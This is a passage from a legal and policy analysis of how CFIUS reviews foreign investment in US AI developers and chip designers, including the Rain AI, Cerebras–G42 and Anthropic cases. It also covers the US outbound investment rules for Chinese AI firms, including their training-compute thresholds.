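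CFIUS defines threat by what the foreign person might do, so product integrity is not the same as model safety. The definition would cover an investor who might have a backdoor put into a model, but not a model that behaves dangerously because its American developer trained it badly, unless the investor had some part in the problem. The matrix is only a guide, and CFIUS can propose different conditions or recommend that the President block the deal.

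### The rule that limits every remedy

Under Section 721, CFIUS may impose or negotiate conditions only to mitigate a national security risk "that arises as a result of the covered transaction". The President may likewise block a deal only after finding credible evidence that the foreign investor "might take action that threatens to impair the national security".

The President must also find that other laws do not provide "adequate and appropriate authority" to protect national security in the case. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the emergency law behind the first outbound rules, does not count as one of these laws. Without that exception, a company could argue that the President should have declared an emergency instead of using Section 721. CFIUS applies the same test to its own remedies.

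Export controls can make a model a critical technology, but they can also weaken the case for a CFIUS condition. If Commerce could refuse a license to send the model's weights to the investor, the parties could argue that CFIUS does not need a condition covering the same transfer. That argument would be weaker for risks that a license does not address, such as the investor's influence over the board.

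For the fund with an observer's seat, CFIUS could readily justify keeping the observer out of technical sessions and barring the developer from sending the fund unpublished training methods. Both conditions limit access that the deal would give the fund. CFIUS would find it much harder to justify requiring outside tests of every model before release, because that requirement would not respond to anything in the deal.

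The answer could change if the investor gained control, because a foreign owner might be able to order the release of a model that the developer's own staff considered unsafe. CFIUS could then argue that the deal created this risk and require government-approved US directors to make release decisions. That condition would still address the owner's power over releases, and would not set a safety standard for the directors to apply.

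In practice, CFIUS may be able to get somewhat more than the rule allows. The parties negotiate in private, often with a closing date approaching, and a developer that wants the investment has little reason to fight over one extra condition. Outsiders rarely see the terms, so they can seldom object.

### Conditions and penalties

CFIUS has to be satisfied that a mitigation agreement resolves its concerns, so it considers whether the agreement is likely to work and whether officials can verify, monitor and enforce it. Officials can fairly easily use attendance records to check an agreement to keep an observer out of certain meetings, but a promise by the observer not to use something already learned is much harder to check.

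In 2025, CFIUS used conditions that would translate easily to an AI developer:

- *Access:* limits on sharing intellectual property and technical information, separate computer networks, and approval before foreign nationals visit.
- *Location:* facilities and equipment that must stay in the United States, and notice to the government before data moves to another site.
- *Governance:* a security committee, a government-approved director or board observer, and a security officer whom the government approves, who is often required to be a US citizen.
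- *The investor's role:* limits on communication with the company, and government approval before the investor acquires more shares or rights.
- *Supply:* a promise to keep serving the government for a set period, and consultation before certain business decisions.

CFIUS can also separate ownership from control through a proxy agreement, under which the foreign investor keeps its economic interest but people acceptable to the government exercise its governance rights. According to Kirkland & Ellis, CFIUS first named such agreements in its 2025 report. For an AI developer, a proxy agreement would address the investor's votes but not its influence as a source of future funding.

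During a review or investigation, CFIUS can suspend a deal that the parties have not completed. If they have already completed it, CFIUS can impose interim conditions, such as cutting off the investor's access to research.

A rule that took effect on 26 December 2024 raised the maximum penalties. The maximum for a material misstatement is now $5 million. For skipping a mandatory filing, it is $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a fund that failed to file for a $3 billion stake could in theory face a $3 billion penalty. The maximum for breaching a mitigation agreement made since the rule took effect can also be the value of the transaction.

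CFIUS can also respond to a breach by agreeing on a plan to put things right, requiring the offender to file its later covered transactions for up to five years, or asking a court for an injunction. It disclosed no penalties for 2025, though it made two formal findings that parties had failed to make a mandatory filing. For 2024, Kirkland & Ellis counts four penalties for breaches of mitigation agreements and one for misstatements in a notice.

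### Presidential orders and the courts

The President can suspend or prohibit a deal for as long as the President thinks appropriate, and the Attorney General can ask a court to force a sale. In 2025, the President ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell Jupiter Systems, five years after Suirui had bought it. According to Kirkland & Ellis, Suirui did not comply, and the Justice Department sued. A federal court in Washington rejected due process arguments from Suirui's parent company and granted a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward. The other recent order, in January 2026, concerned semiconductor assets that the Chinese-controlled company HieFo had bought from EMCORE in 2024. It shows that the President's power also covers purchases of only part of a company's business.

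CFIUS reports two presidential prohibitions for 2025, which are more likely to be Jupiter and EMCORE. Kirkland & Ellis instead names Jupiter and Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. President Biden blocked the steel deal in January 2025, but CFIUS counts orders by the year the case was filed, and it treats the blocked deal as a 2024 filing. After President Trump ordered a new review, the deal went ahead under a mitigation agreement, with a "golden share" that gives the government a say in some company decisions.

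Courts cannot review the President's decision to block a deal, or the findings behind it. Other challenges to actions under Section 721 go to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, which can examine classified evidence without showing it to the company.

The main precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2014. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area and filed with CFIUS only after completing the purchase. In 2012, President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court did not review his judgment about the security risk but held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. It said officials should have told Ralls what action they were considering, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to reply.

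A foreign investor in an AI developer could rely on *Ralls* to demand the same procedure, but not to obtain classified intelligence or to have judges decide whether its access to a model was dangerous. Kirkland & Ellis advises companies to assume that negotiating with CFIUS will be more useful than going to court.

### Safe harbor and deals that nobody filed

A covered transaction has a safe harbor once CFIUS has told the parties in writing that its work on the deal is finished, or the President has announced a decision not to act. Officials can still reopen the deal if a party gave false or misleading material information or left out something material. They can also reopen it for a material breach of a mitigation agreement, but only if no other remedy is adequate.

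A safe harbor gives investors certainty, but it works less well when a company is changing rapidly. If CFIUS cleared a foreign investment in 2026, when the developer's best model posed little military risk, it could not reopen the case merely because the developer had a far more capable model by 2028. Unless the investor later gained new rights, officials would depend on the conditions they wrote in 2026.

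A deal without a safe harbor stays open to review indefinitely. CFIUS searches for non-notified transactions using tips, media reports, commercial databases and classified intelligence. In 2025, it identified thousands of possible ones, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for filings in nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it formally asked them to. These figures do not measure how many risky deals CFIUS missed, since many of the thousands may have fallen outside its powers or posed no risk.

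Reviewing a completed deal is harder than reviewing a pending one. The investor may already have learned what CFIUS would have wanted to protect, and officials have to work out what the investor received. A forced sale can take away an investor's shares and board seat, but a former board observer would still know how the developer trains its models. The parties are also in a weaker position, because selling a completed investment usually costs more than changing its terms beforehand.

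### Conditions under the America First Investment Policy

CFIUS states in its annual report that it adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 notices in 2025, or 12% of the total. Kirkland & Ellis uses this figure and describes mitigation as steady. HSF Kramer takes a figure of 15 notices, or 7%, from the same report and describes a decline.

The 15 are deals that CFIUS cleared after the parties accepted mitigation. The larger figure, 25, also includes two agreements and five sets of conditions for deals that the parties abandoned, and interim measures in two cases. CFIUS does not explain the remaining one, but it may be a case in a footnote in which the parties negotiated interim measures. The smaller figure is the right one for how often CFIUS approves a deal on conditions. It fell by one from 2024, when there were 16 conditional clearances by Kirkland & Ellis's count.

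In the America First Investment Policy of 21 February 2025, President Trump criticized "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements and favored concrete actions with time limits instead, according to HSF Kramer. The policy also directs officials to restrict foreign adversaries' investment in strategic sectors and to ease investment by allies that keep their distance from those adversaries. In a borderline case involving an adversary, CFIUS may therefore be more inclined to seek a prohibition than to supervise the company for years.

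The Treasury launched the Known Investor pilot in May 2025 to speed up cases for allied investors. Participants, who include some of the most frequent filers, answer a detailed questionnaire before they have a deal to submit, so officials can examine their ownership and foreign ties in advance. The Treasury asked for public comments in February 2026 and was still working through them in August. The pilot does not change which deals CFIUS can review or how Section 721 works, so a known investor still needs clearance for each deal to get a safe harbor.

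CFIUS made only a limited move away from long-term conditions in 2025. It ended 23 agreements or sets of conditions during the year but was still monitoring 234 at year-end, down from 242 a year earlier. Its new terms still included annual reports and independent audits. Time-limited actions, such as moving a database or removing an investor's account from a network, work well for some risks but less well when an investor keeps a board seat at a company that develops new models every few months.

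### How a review can fail

The simplest failure is that nobody files, and CFIUS does not find the deal until the investor has had access for years. The risk is greatest when the parties wrongly conclude that the developer has no critical technology.

The parties can also drop the rights that make a deal reviewable, as when the state fund invests its $3 billion without an observer's seat or technical reports. This usefully removes the fund's formal route to the developer's secrets, but the developer still depends on the fund's money. If a secret understanding restored the rights, CFIUS would have to discover it before it could act.

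Even good conditions can fail if nobody checks compliance. CFIUS made 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024. Kirkland & Ellis thinks gaps in government funding explain the drop better than a change of policy does. If each visit covered a different agreement, the 2025 visits covered about one in six of the 234 agreements. CFIUS also uses company reports, outside monitors and virtual inspections, so the others may still have been checked. But a company's report may not reveal that an engineer gave an investor access to a restricted system.

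Section 721 suspends the deadlines for CFIUS cases when Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 suspended them for more than 120 days in total. If CFIUS had accepted a notice on 1 January 2026, its 45-day review would normally have ended on 14 February, but the two lapses in early 2026 would have moved the deadline to early May.

Such a delay mostly hurts the parties to a pending deal, because an AI developer may need the money for computing before officials finish the review. If the deal has already closed, the delay can help the investor, which may keep its access in the meantime unless CFIUS has imposed interim conditions.

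## How CFIUS has dealt with AI firms and their foreign investors

Few CFIUS cases involving AI firms are public, and the two clearest concern companies that design chips rather than train models. Over the same years, foreign state funds bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, sometimes for billions of dollars. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether CFIUS looked at those investments.

### A Saudi fund leaves Rain AI

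Rain AI was a small Silicon Valley company that designed AI chips inspired by the brain. Sam Altman of OpenAI was an early backer. In 2022 Rain raised $25 million, with Prosperity7, a venture fund controlled by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, as a lead investor. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to undo the investment, according to Bloomberg News' *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). The data firm PitchBook recorded Grep VC, an American investment firm, as the buyer of the shares.

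Bloomberg's account of CFIUS's order comes from unnamed sources. CFIUS declined to discuss the case, and neither Rain nor the two funds replied to questions. PitchBook's record supports the claim that Prosperity7 sold but does not show why.

Prosperity7's rights in Rain are not public either. Lead investors often ask for a board seat or regular briefings, and a chip designer may well make a critical technology, so CFIUS could plausibly have had the power to act. Bloomberg News connected the case to growing American suspicion of Middle Eastern funds with ties to China, where Aramco has invested billions of dollars in the energy sector. On that account, officials worried more that Rain's designs might reach China than about what Saudi Arabia would do with them.

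The deal's small size did not protect it from CFIUS. Rain's whole funding round was worth less than a thousandth of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in one round in February 2026. CFIUS can more easily act against a fund with a board seat at a tiny chip company than against one that invests billions in a frontier developer and receives only shares.

### G42 gives up its votes in Cerebras

The Californian company Cerebras makes very large AI chips. When it was preparing to go public in 2024, the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42 was a major investor and its largest customer. G42 accounted for more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue and planned to buy more than 22 million shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). A CNBC report carried by NBC Miami put the price at $335 million.

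G42 had once worked closely with the Chinese company Huawei, and members of Congress had raised concerns about G42's ties to China. CP24 (2025) reports that G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States before Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Because this was a US investment in a foreign company, the agreement does not look like an ordinary CFIUS condition, but it shows that the US government already had doubts about G42 when the Cerebras filing arrived.

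Cerebras and G42 filed voluntarily with CFIUS for a sale of voting shares to G42. They then changed the terms to give G42 non-voting shares instead. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the filing because, according to Newsio (2025), they did not believe CFIUS had jurisdiction over sales of non-voting securities. AGBI (2025) reported that the unfinished review was still delaying Cerebras's listing in March 2025. On 31 March, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS.

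The companies' legal argument was weaker than it sounds because, although giving up votes makes control less likely, CFIUS can review a minority investment in a TID US business even if the investor has no votes. If G42 had kept an observer's seat at a company that designs advanced chips, CFIUS could probably have reviewed the purchase whatever class of shares it bought. The six months that followed the request suggest that officials did not simply accept the argument, although the change of administration in January 2025 may also have slowed them.

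It is also unclear what Cerebras meant by "resolved." EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reports, citing the prospectus, that CFIUS clearance was unnecessary because the shares were non-voting. But "resolved" could also describe a formal clearance or an informal understanding with officials. The difference matters to investors because a deal gets safe harbor only if CFIUS formally concludes the case.

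The non-voting shares got Cerebras past the review, but by December 2025 G42 was no longer on its list of investors, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). G42 was still the biggest customer, and Cerebras was preparing a new attempt to go public. It is unknown whether CFIUS had anything to do with G42's exit. Changing the class of a customer's shares does not remove the influence it has from providing most of a company's revenue.

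### Anthropic turns down Saudi money

In the third well-known case, a frontier AI developer itself refused a foreign investor. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, it owned about 8% of Anthropic, according to BTW Media. In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate put the shares up for sale to repay creditors. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* reports that Anthropic's founders, who had the right to vet buyers, ruled out Saudi Arabia. They were reportedly concerned about national security and about Saudi Arabia's human rights record and relations with China.

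They did not rule out the rest of the Gulf. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, remained a potential buyer. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* describes court papers that list 24 buyers for 29.5 million Anthropic shares. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, an Abu Dhabi company that BTW Media links to Mubadala, which agreed to pay $500 million for 16.6 million shares.

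ATIC therefore bought about 56% of the shares on sale. If those shares were two-thirds of an 8% stake, its purchase came to roughly 3% of Anthropic, about nine times the 0.33% stake in the earlier example. Even so, CFIUS could review the purchase only if ATIC also got control or one of the rights that make a minority stake reviewable.

Unlike CFIUS, Anthropic could turn away a buyer over human rights, which is not in itself a national security ground, and it did not have to show that the sale would create a risk. But a company can drop such a policy whenever it likes, for instance when it needs a lot of money for computing. Anthropic later accepted investment from Qatar and, in its own funding rounds, from Abu Dhabi.

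### Foreign money in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment company that G42 and Mubadala set up in 2024, holds shares in three leading American AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence*. G42 is also the firm whose share purchase held up the Cerebras listing. MGX's percentages are not public.

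Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has been more open about its investments. GIC and the American firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). GIC had already invested significantly in an earlier $13 billion round. In May, it co-led the next round with five other firms, and it named MGX and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, among the significant investors (GIC, 2026).

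The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) invested in Anthropic in a 2025 funding round and again in the May round, which Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* puts at $65 billion. Gulf News describes QIA as Anthropic's first Middle Eastern backer, but that is true only of direct investment in the company, since ATIC had bought FTX's Anthropic shares a year earlier.

These large sums bought small percentages of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) gives the company's valuation after the May round as $965 billion. If that includes the new money, all the investors in the round, foreign and American, together bought about 6.7% of the company. GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in total, according to a Bloomberg figure in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. That would have bought 1.2% of Anthropic at the February valuation or 0.5% at the May valuation. GIC's actual stake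 depends on how much it bought earlier at lower valuations.

When CFIUS decides whether a foreign government could gain control of a company, it can consider the holdings of funds linked to that government together. GIC and Temasek both belong to the government of Singapore, and MGX and Mubadala both have ties to the government of Abu Dhabi. If ATIC kept its shares, Abu Dhabi has invested in Anthropic by two routes. Even combined, such holdings would fall far short of a majority.

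SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reported a stake of about 11% in OpenAI at the end of 2025. The stake is too large for the CFIUS exception for passive holdings of 10% or less, and Japan is not an excepted foreign state. CFIUS's power to review the stake still depends on SoftBank's rights in OpenAI. The mandatory filing requirement based on foreign-government ownership would not apply, because SoftBank is not state-owned.

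In December 2024, xAI named MGX, QIA and the Saudi investment company Kingdom Holding among its investors. Funding announcements seldom describe board seats, vetoes or information rights, which a lawyer would need to know to decide whether any of these investments was a covered transaction.

Some critics object to foreign investment regardless of the rights that come with it. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accused Anthropic of a double standard because it warned about authoritarian governments' use of AI while Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. This criticism is mainly about Anthropic's consistency, whereas CFIUS would have to find that the investment itself created a security risk. A government's record of repression at home does not establish that.

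### What Anthropic's listing made public

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The listing revealed much about who governs the company but little about its foreign shareholders. The only significant shareholders it disclosed are Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent. The prospectus does not name investors that hold less than 5% and are not selling shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable. At the $1.4 trillion valuation expected shortly before the listing, a foreign fund could own almost $70 billion of Anthropic's shares without being named in the prospectus.

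Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. The one known foreign buyer among them is TSMC Partners, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, which left $6 billion for the other five. Even if TSMC Partners had bought all $6 billion, it would own about 0.4% of Anthropic.

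Buying control of Anthropic on the stock market would be very hard. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, carry none. A company owned by the founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board.

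Anthropic's Class A holders together have 49.9% of the general vote. A foreign state's fund would need just over half of all Class A shares to reach the 25% voting threshold for a mandatory CFIUS filing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that even a buyer of every Class A share could not outvote the founders or choose most of the directors. A foreign investor that wanted real influence would have to negotiate for it separately, and such a side agreement could make the investment reviewable.

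Class N shares generally convert into Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Nvidia sold its shares to a foreign fund, the fund would get votes that Nvidia did not have. Those votes alone would not make the purchase a covered investment, but the fund would have to count them towards the CFIUS percentages.

A prospectus can also reveal a CFIUS case. CFIUS must keep filings confidential, but a company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers about serious risks to its business. That is how the public learned about the voluntary notice that Cerebras and G42 filed. According to Gulf News, OpenAI has signaled that it may go public in 2027. Its prospectus would be a good place to look for SoftBank's rights.

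### Why the absence of a known filing proves little

If MGX's investment in xAI never appears in any account of CFIUS's work, an outsider can't tell why. The parties may have filed and received clearance in private, left out every right that would have made the investment reviewable, or skipped a filing they should have made.

Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 18 notices with CFIUS in 2025, the third-highest number after China and Japan, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. Singaporean investors filed 13 declarations, almost three times as many as in 2024. These figures do not show which American companies the investors were investing in.

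Parties filed 17 notices with CFIUS in semiconductor manufacturing in 2025, up from four in 2024. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report Highlights Increasing National Security Scrutiny* reports 16 in 2023, so 2024 was probably unusual. Across all industries, National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* counts 166 reviewed deals that involved American companies with critical technologies, up from 150 in 2024.

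CFIUS can also look into a deal that nobody filed. Under a rule from late 2024, it can ask the parties for information to determine whether such a deal is a covered transaction, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Officials could therefore ask MGX what rights it has in a developer before establishing that they have the power to review the investment. Such an inquiry would normally stay private. CFIUS seldom goes on to demand a filing. Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025* lists nine demands in 2025, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2023.

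None of the known outright bans concerned a frontier AI developer. Because the President has to announce such bans, the lack of an announcement is good evidence that none was imposed, but it is not good evidence that CFIUS took no other action.

### Deterrence or small stakes

CFIUS may influence AI deals mostly by deterrence. Investors' lawyers know what reportedly happened to Prosperity7, so they may advise clients to give up board seats and technical briefings before signing. Cerebras and G42 changed their terms after filing, so the change became public. If other parties made the same change earlier, there would be no public record of it.

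But CFIUS may have done little to hinder Gulf and allied investment. A sovereign fund that wants a financial return may never have asked for a board seat, in which case CFIUS did not cause its passivity. Both explanations fit what outsiders can see, which is very large investments with small percentages and few known rights. Early drafts of the agreements would help distinguish the two by showing whether the investors had once asked for more.

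For frontier developers, the evidence favors the second explanation, at least for funding. After Bloomberg's report about Rain, GIC went from joining Anthropic's rounds to leading one, and MGX invested in three rival developers. If CFIUS deterred these funds, it affected only the rights they asked for, since they still invested. Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money is weak evidence for deterrence, because the founders had their own reasons for refusing it.

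The contrast between G42's trouble at Cerebras and MGX's success is only suggestive, because the two situations differ. Cerebras designed advanced chips and depended on G42 for most of its revenue, while MGX was one of many investors in each developer. American policy also changed in between. Under the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, an Abu Dhabi fund that kept its distance from China could expect an easier review than G42 had in 2024.

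### Where lawyers expect scrutiny next

Mark Skerry, a partner at Simpson Thacher who advises clients on CFIUS, told MLex (2026) that the committee now scrutinizes AI agents most closely, meaning programs that plan and carry out a series of tasks to reach a goal. He considers defense particularly sensitive, as start-ups there sell AI-enabled drones and cybersecurity tools to the Pentagon and foreign investment anywhere in the supply chain can raise questions. He also expects CFIUS to ask how AI decides what people see on social media, because a slight adjustment could change many Americans' understanding of an issue.

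This is one practitioner's impression, and the cases that reach his firm may not be typical. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, was less specific at a conference in Washington in June 2026. He said AI is hard to treat as a separate technology because companies are building it into almost every product. CFIUS therefore asks how someone could turn a given use of AI into a weapon, especially in combination with fields such as biotechnology. He also mentioned data centers as a concern.

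According to PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis also expects CFIUS to look at foreign investment in American data centers, particularly those with advanced computing technology or large stores of sensitive data. CFIUS's power over minority stakes has more gaps than the lawyers' warnings might suggest. An ordinary data center is not listed infrastructure, and a company does not make a critical technology merely by running chips bought from Nvidia. Whether CFIUS can review a foreign fund's 20% stake and board seat may therefore depend on whose data the company holds.

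A foreign company that builds a new data center in the United States without buying an existing business may avoid CFIUS review unless the site is near a sensitive facility. According to Dechert, the America First Investment Policy directs officials to consider wider powers over any such project that could give foreign adversaries strategic access or leverage.

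## Deciding whether a US investment in a foreign AI firm is banned or reportable

Part 850 currently determines whether an American's investment in a foreign AI company is banned, reportable or outside the outbound program. The answer depends first on who is investing, what they receive, how closely the company is tied to a listed country, what the investor knew, and whether an exception applies. The kind of AI the company develops matters only after those questions are settled. Under the proposed Part 851, the questions would stay the same but some of the answers would change, especially the one about AI.

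### Who counts as an American investor

Part 850, as republished by CustomsMobile, defines a US person as any US citizen or permanent resident (wherever they live), any entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. National Law Review gives the same definition for Part 851. A Chinese citizen with a green card who invests in a Shanghai start-up therefore has to follow the outbound rules, although CFIUS would treat her as foreign if she bought a company in California.

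A US parent must also report any deal by a foreign company it controls that it would have had to report as the investor, and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent any deal that the rules would ban it from making itself. It counts as the parent if it holds more than half of the votes or of the board's voting power, if it is the general partner, or, for a fund, if it is the investment adviser.

Part 850 counts indirect holdings as CFIUS does, treating a majority holding as 100%. If a US company owns 60% of a Singapore company, and the Singapore company owns 60% of a Chinese fund, the US company therefore controls the fund. If the US company owned exactly half of the Singapore company, its holding in the fund would count as only 30%, which is not control.

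Americans who work for foreign investors have a narrower duty. Part 850 bars them from "knowingly directing" a deal that would be banned for a US person, so an American partner at a London fund usually steps aside from such deals. The proposal would also make them personally notify the Treasury of reportable deals they direct, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026). This would hardly matter for AI, because the proposal leaves no reportable AI deals. The American partner would have to stay out of all the fund's covered investments in Chinese AI developers.

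### What counts as an investment

Part 850 covers buying shares, convertible notes and other rights to acquire shares, loans that give the lender a share of profits or a right to appoint directors, joint ventures, new operations in China, and some stakes in foreign funds. It does not cover an ordinary loan, even if the borrower pledges shares as security. If the borrower defaults and the lender takes the shares, Part 850 generally covers that acquisition, provided the borrower pledged the shares on or after 2 January 2025 and the lender knew what kind of company they were in.

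An investor in a convertible note has to apply the test twice, when buying the note and when converting it into shares. Someone who buys a note in a small Chinese software company today may have nothing to report, but could find the conversion banned once Part 851 is in force, unless the final rule protects older notes.

Unlike CFIUS, the outbound program covers businesses that the investor starts from scratch. An American developer that leases offices and hires researchers in Shanghai makes an outbound covered transaction if it plans for the new operation to do listed AI work. A joint venture with a Chinese partner counts wherever the venture is located, and Holland & Knight notes that under Part 851 it would count even if the partners don't form a new company.

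Both versions mostly exclude ordinary trade. The proposal would exempt supply contracts and other arrangements that are secondary to a covered deal, but not contracts that transfer technology or technical knowledge. The Treasury has asked for comments on what the term "contractual arrangements" should cover.

When an American invests through a fund, the fund's nationality affects who must apply the rules. If an American venture fund buys into a Chinese company, the fund is a US person and must apply them itself. If an American pension plan puts money into a Singapore venture fund, the plan may have to apply them. Its stake is covered if it knew that the fund would probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies and the fund then makes an investment that the rules would cover if an American made it. Holland & Knight adds that, under the proposal, buying into a fund that already holds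 such investments could also count as an indirect covered transaction.

### Whether the company is a covered foreign person

A covered foreign person is usually a person or company from a listed country that works on a listed technology. China is the only country listed under Part 850. A company counts as Chinese if it is registered or headquartered in China, has its principal place of business there, or is controlled by the Chinese government. A company registered elsewhere also counts if Chinese persons together hold at least half of its shares, voting rights or board votes.

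If Chinese citizens own half of one company and that company owns half of another, both companies count as Chinese under the 50% test, although the citizens' indirect share of the second is only a quarter. Read literally, the test also covers American companies, such as a Delaware start-up half owned by Chinese citizens who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

A parent company can be a covered foreign person because of what it owns. Suppose a Cayman Islands company with mainly European shareholders holds a stake in a Beijing AI laboratory and gets 55% of its revenue from the laboratory. The Cayman company is covered because more than half of its revenue comes from a Chinese company engaged in a listed activity. Part 850 applies the same 50% test to net income, capital spending and operating costs.

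Part 851 would make it harder to escape these tests by moving abroad. It would cover any company that a Chinese person can direct through votes, a contract or other means, whereas Part 850 applies that kind of control test only to the Chinese government. If Chinese founders held 30% of the shares in a company run from Singapore and had a contractual right to appoint its chief executive, Part 851 would probably treat the company as Chinese, though Part 850 probably would not. The proposal would also widen "principal place of business" to include the place where a company carries out its main activities, so it could cover a company with an office in Singapore and most of its engineers in Wuhan.

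The definition would cover the five countries that Congress added as well as China. Adding most of them matters little because of existing sanctions, but Wiseman and Tang point out that the Treasury proposed including Russia only days after President Trump waived sanctions on it. If sanctions on Russia loosen further, the outbound rules could become the main American restriction on investing in Russian AI. National Law Review reports that the proposal covers only Venezuela's former Maduro government, not the Delcy Rodríguez government that the United States recognized in March 2026.

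### What the investor knew or should have known

For most kinds of investment, the rules apply only if the investor knew the relevant facts at the time of the investment. Knowing a fact includes being aware of a high probability that it is true, or having reason to know it. For example, an investor who avoids asking a robotics company about its police contracts cannot rely on ignorance of them.

Making a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" protects an investor. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Outbound Investment Regulations to Take Effect on January 2, 2025* (2024) traces the knowledge standard to American export controls and lists promises in the investment contract among the key factors the Treasury considers. For an AI company, a useful promise would cover how much computing it used to train its models, who its customers are, and what it plans to build next.

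Under Part 851, another factor would be whether the investor considered information from the Treasury, including any assessment that the company might be working on a listed technology. The Treasury could also publish a database of covered foreign persons, but would not have to. An investor who went ahead after such a warning would find it hard to claim ignorance.

Investors could also ask the Treasury for its view of a deal, but only if they had a direct financial interest in a real, pending transaction whose main terms were already in a binding document. The Treasury could decline to answer and would not be bound by any answer it gave. An answer would protect investors much less than a CFIUS clearance, which gives the parties a safe harbor.

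An investor can go ahead with a reportable deal but must normally notify the Treasury within 30 days after completion. If the investor learns only later that the deal was reportable, the 30 days run from that discovery, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026).

### Exceptions for passive and small investments

Americans can generally buy publicly traded shares, even in a Chinese company whose private shares would be off limits. A stake in a foreign fund is excepted if it is no more than $2 million, or if the investor has a binding contractual assurance about how the fund will use the money. In *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026), Dechert expects Part 851 to keep the main exceptions for passive investment largely unchanged. According to Holland & Knight, the proposal would require an investor to add up its money across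 a fund's related vehicles. Someone who put $1.5 million into a fund and $700,000 into a related co-investment vehicle would exceed the limit and need the assurance.

Part 851 would add exceptions for bank lending and for underwriters, who could hold shares temporarily while bringing a company to market. Kelley Drye's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Rule On U.S. Outbound Investment* (2026) also lists an exception for transactions that began before Congress passed the COINS Act.

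According to Holland & Knight, the new $50,000 exception applies only to reportable deals. Wiseman and Tang describe it more broadly, reporting that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000. The exception covers investments that total no more than $50,000 over the preceding 12 months. If an investor put $20,000 into the same Chinese maker of older chips three times within a year, the third investment would bring the total above the limit. The exception would not help with AI investments, and even a $5,000 private investment in a Chinese chatbot company would be banned.

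### Which AI firms Part 850 covers

Part 850 bans an outbound covered transaction if the foreign company develops an AI system that meets any of these tests:

- The company designed the system exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends it for such a use.
- Training the system took more than 10^25 operations.
- Training it took more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

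If none of these applies, the investor must still report the deal if the company develops an AI system that meets one of the lower tests:

- The company designed it for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, even if it has other uses too.
- The company intends it for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a computer system) or controlling robots.
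- Training it took more than 10^23 operations.

The word "exclusively" means that designing software for both civilian and intelligence use does not by itself make an investment banned. Suppose a company designs camera software that can recognize faces for both shops and police intelligence units. The deal is reportable if the company only built the software so that intelligence units could use it, but banned if it intends to supply them. The software may be identical in both cases, so an investor may have to judge the company's intent from contracts, sales plans and internal messages.

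A Chinese company with even one model trained using more than 10^25 operations is closed to covered American investment, even if the money would fund only another product, such as a translation app. A deal that would otherwise be reportable is also banned if the company is on certain US government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign companies that face special export restrictions. Part 851 would add the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies, and a deal could be banned because an affiliate or subsidiary of the company was on a list.

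Under Part 850, a company that builds on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it helps design the underlying model or substantively modifies it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, does not by itself make the company a developer if it is strictly for the company's own non-commercial use, with exceptions for sensitive uses such as mass surveillance.

### Counting a model's training operations

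For the language models that dominate today, there is a standard estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

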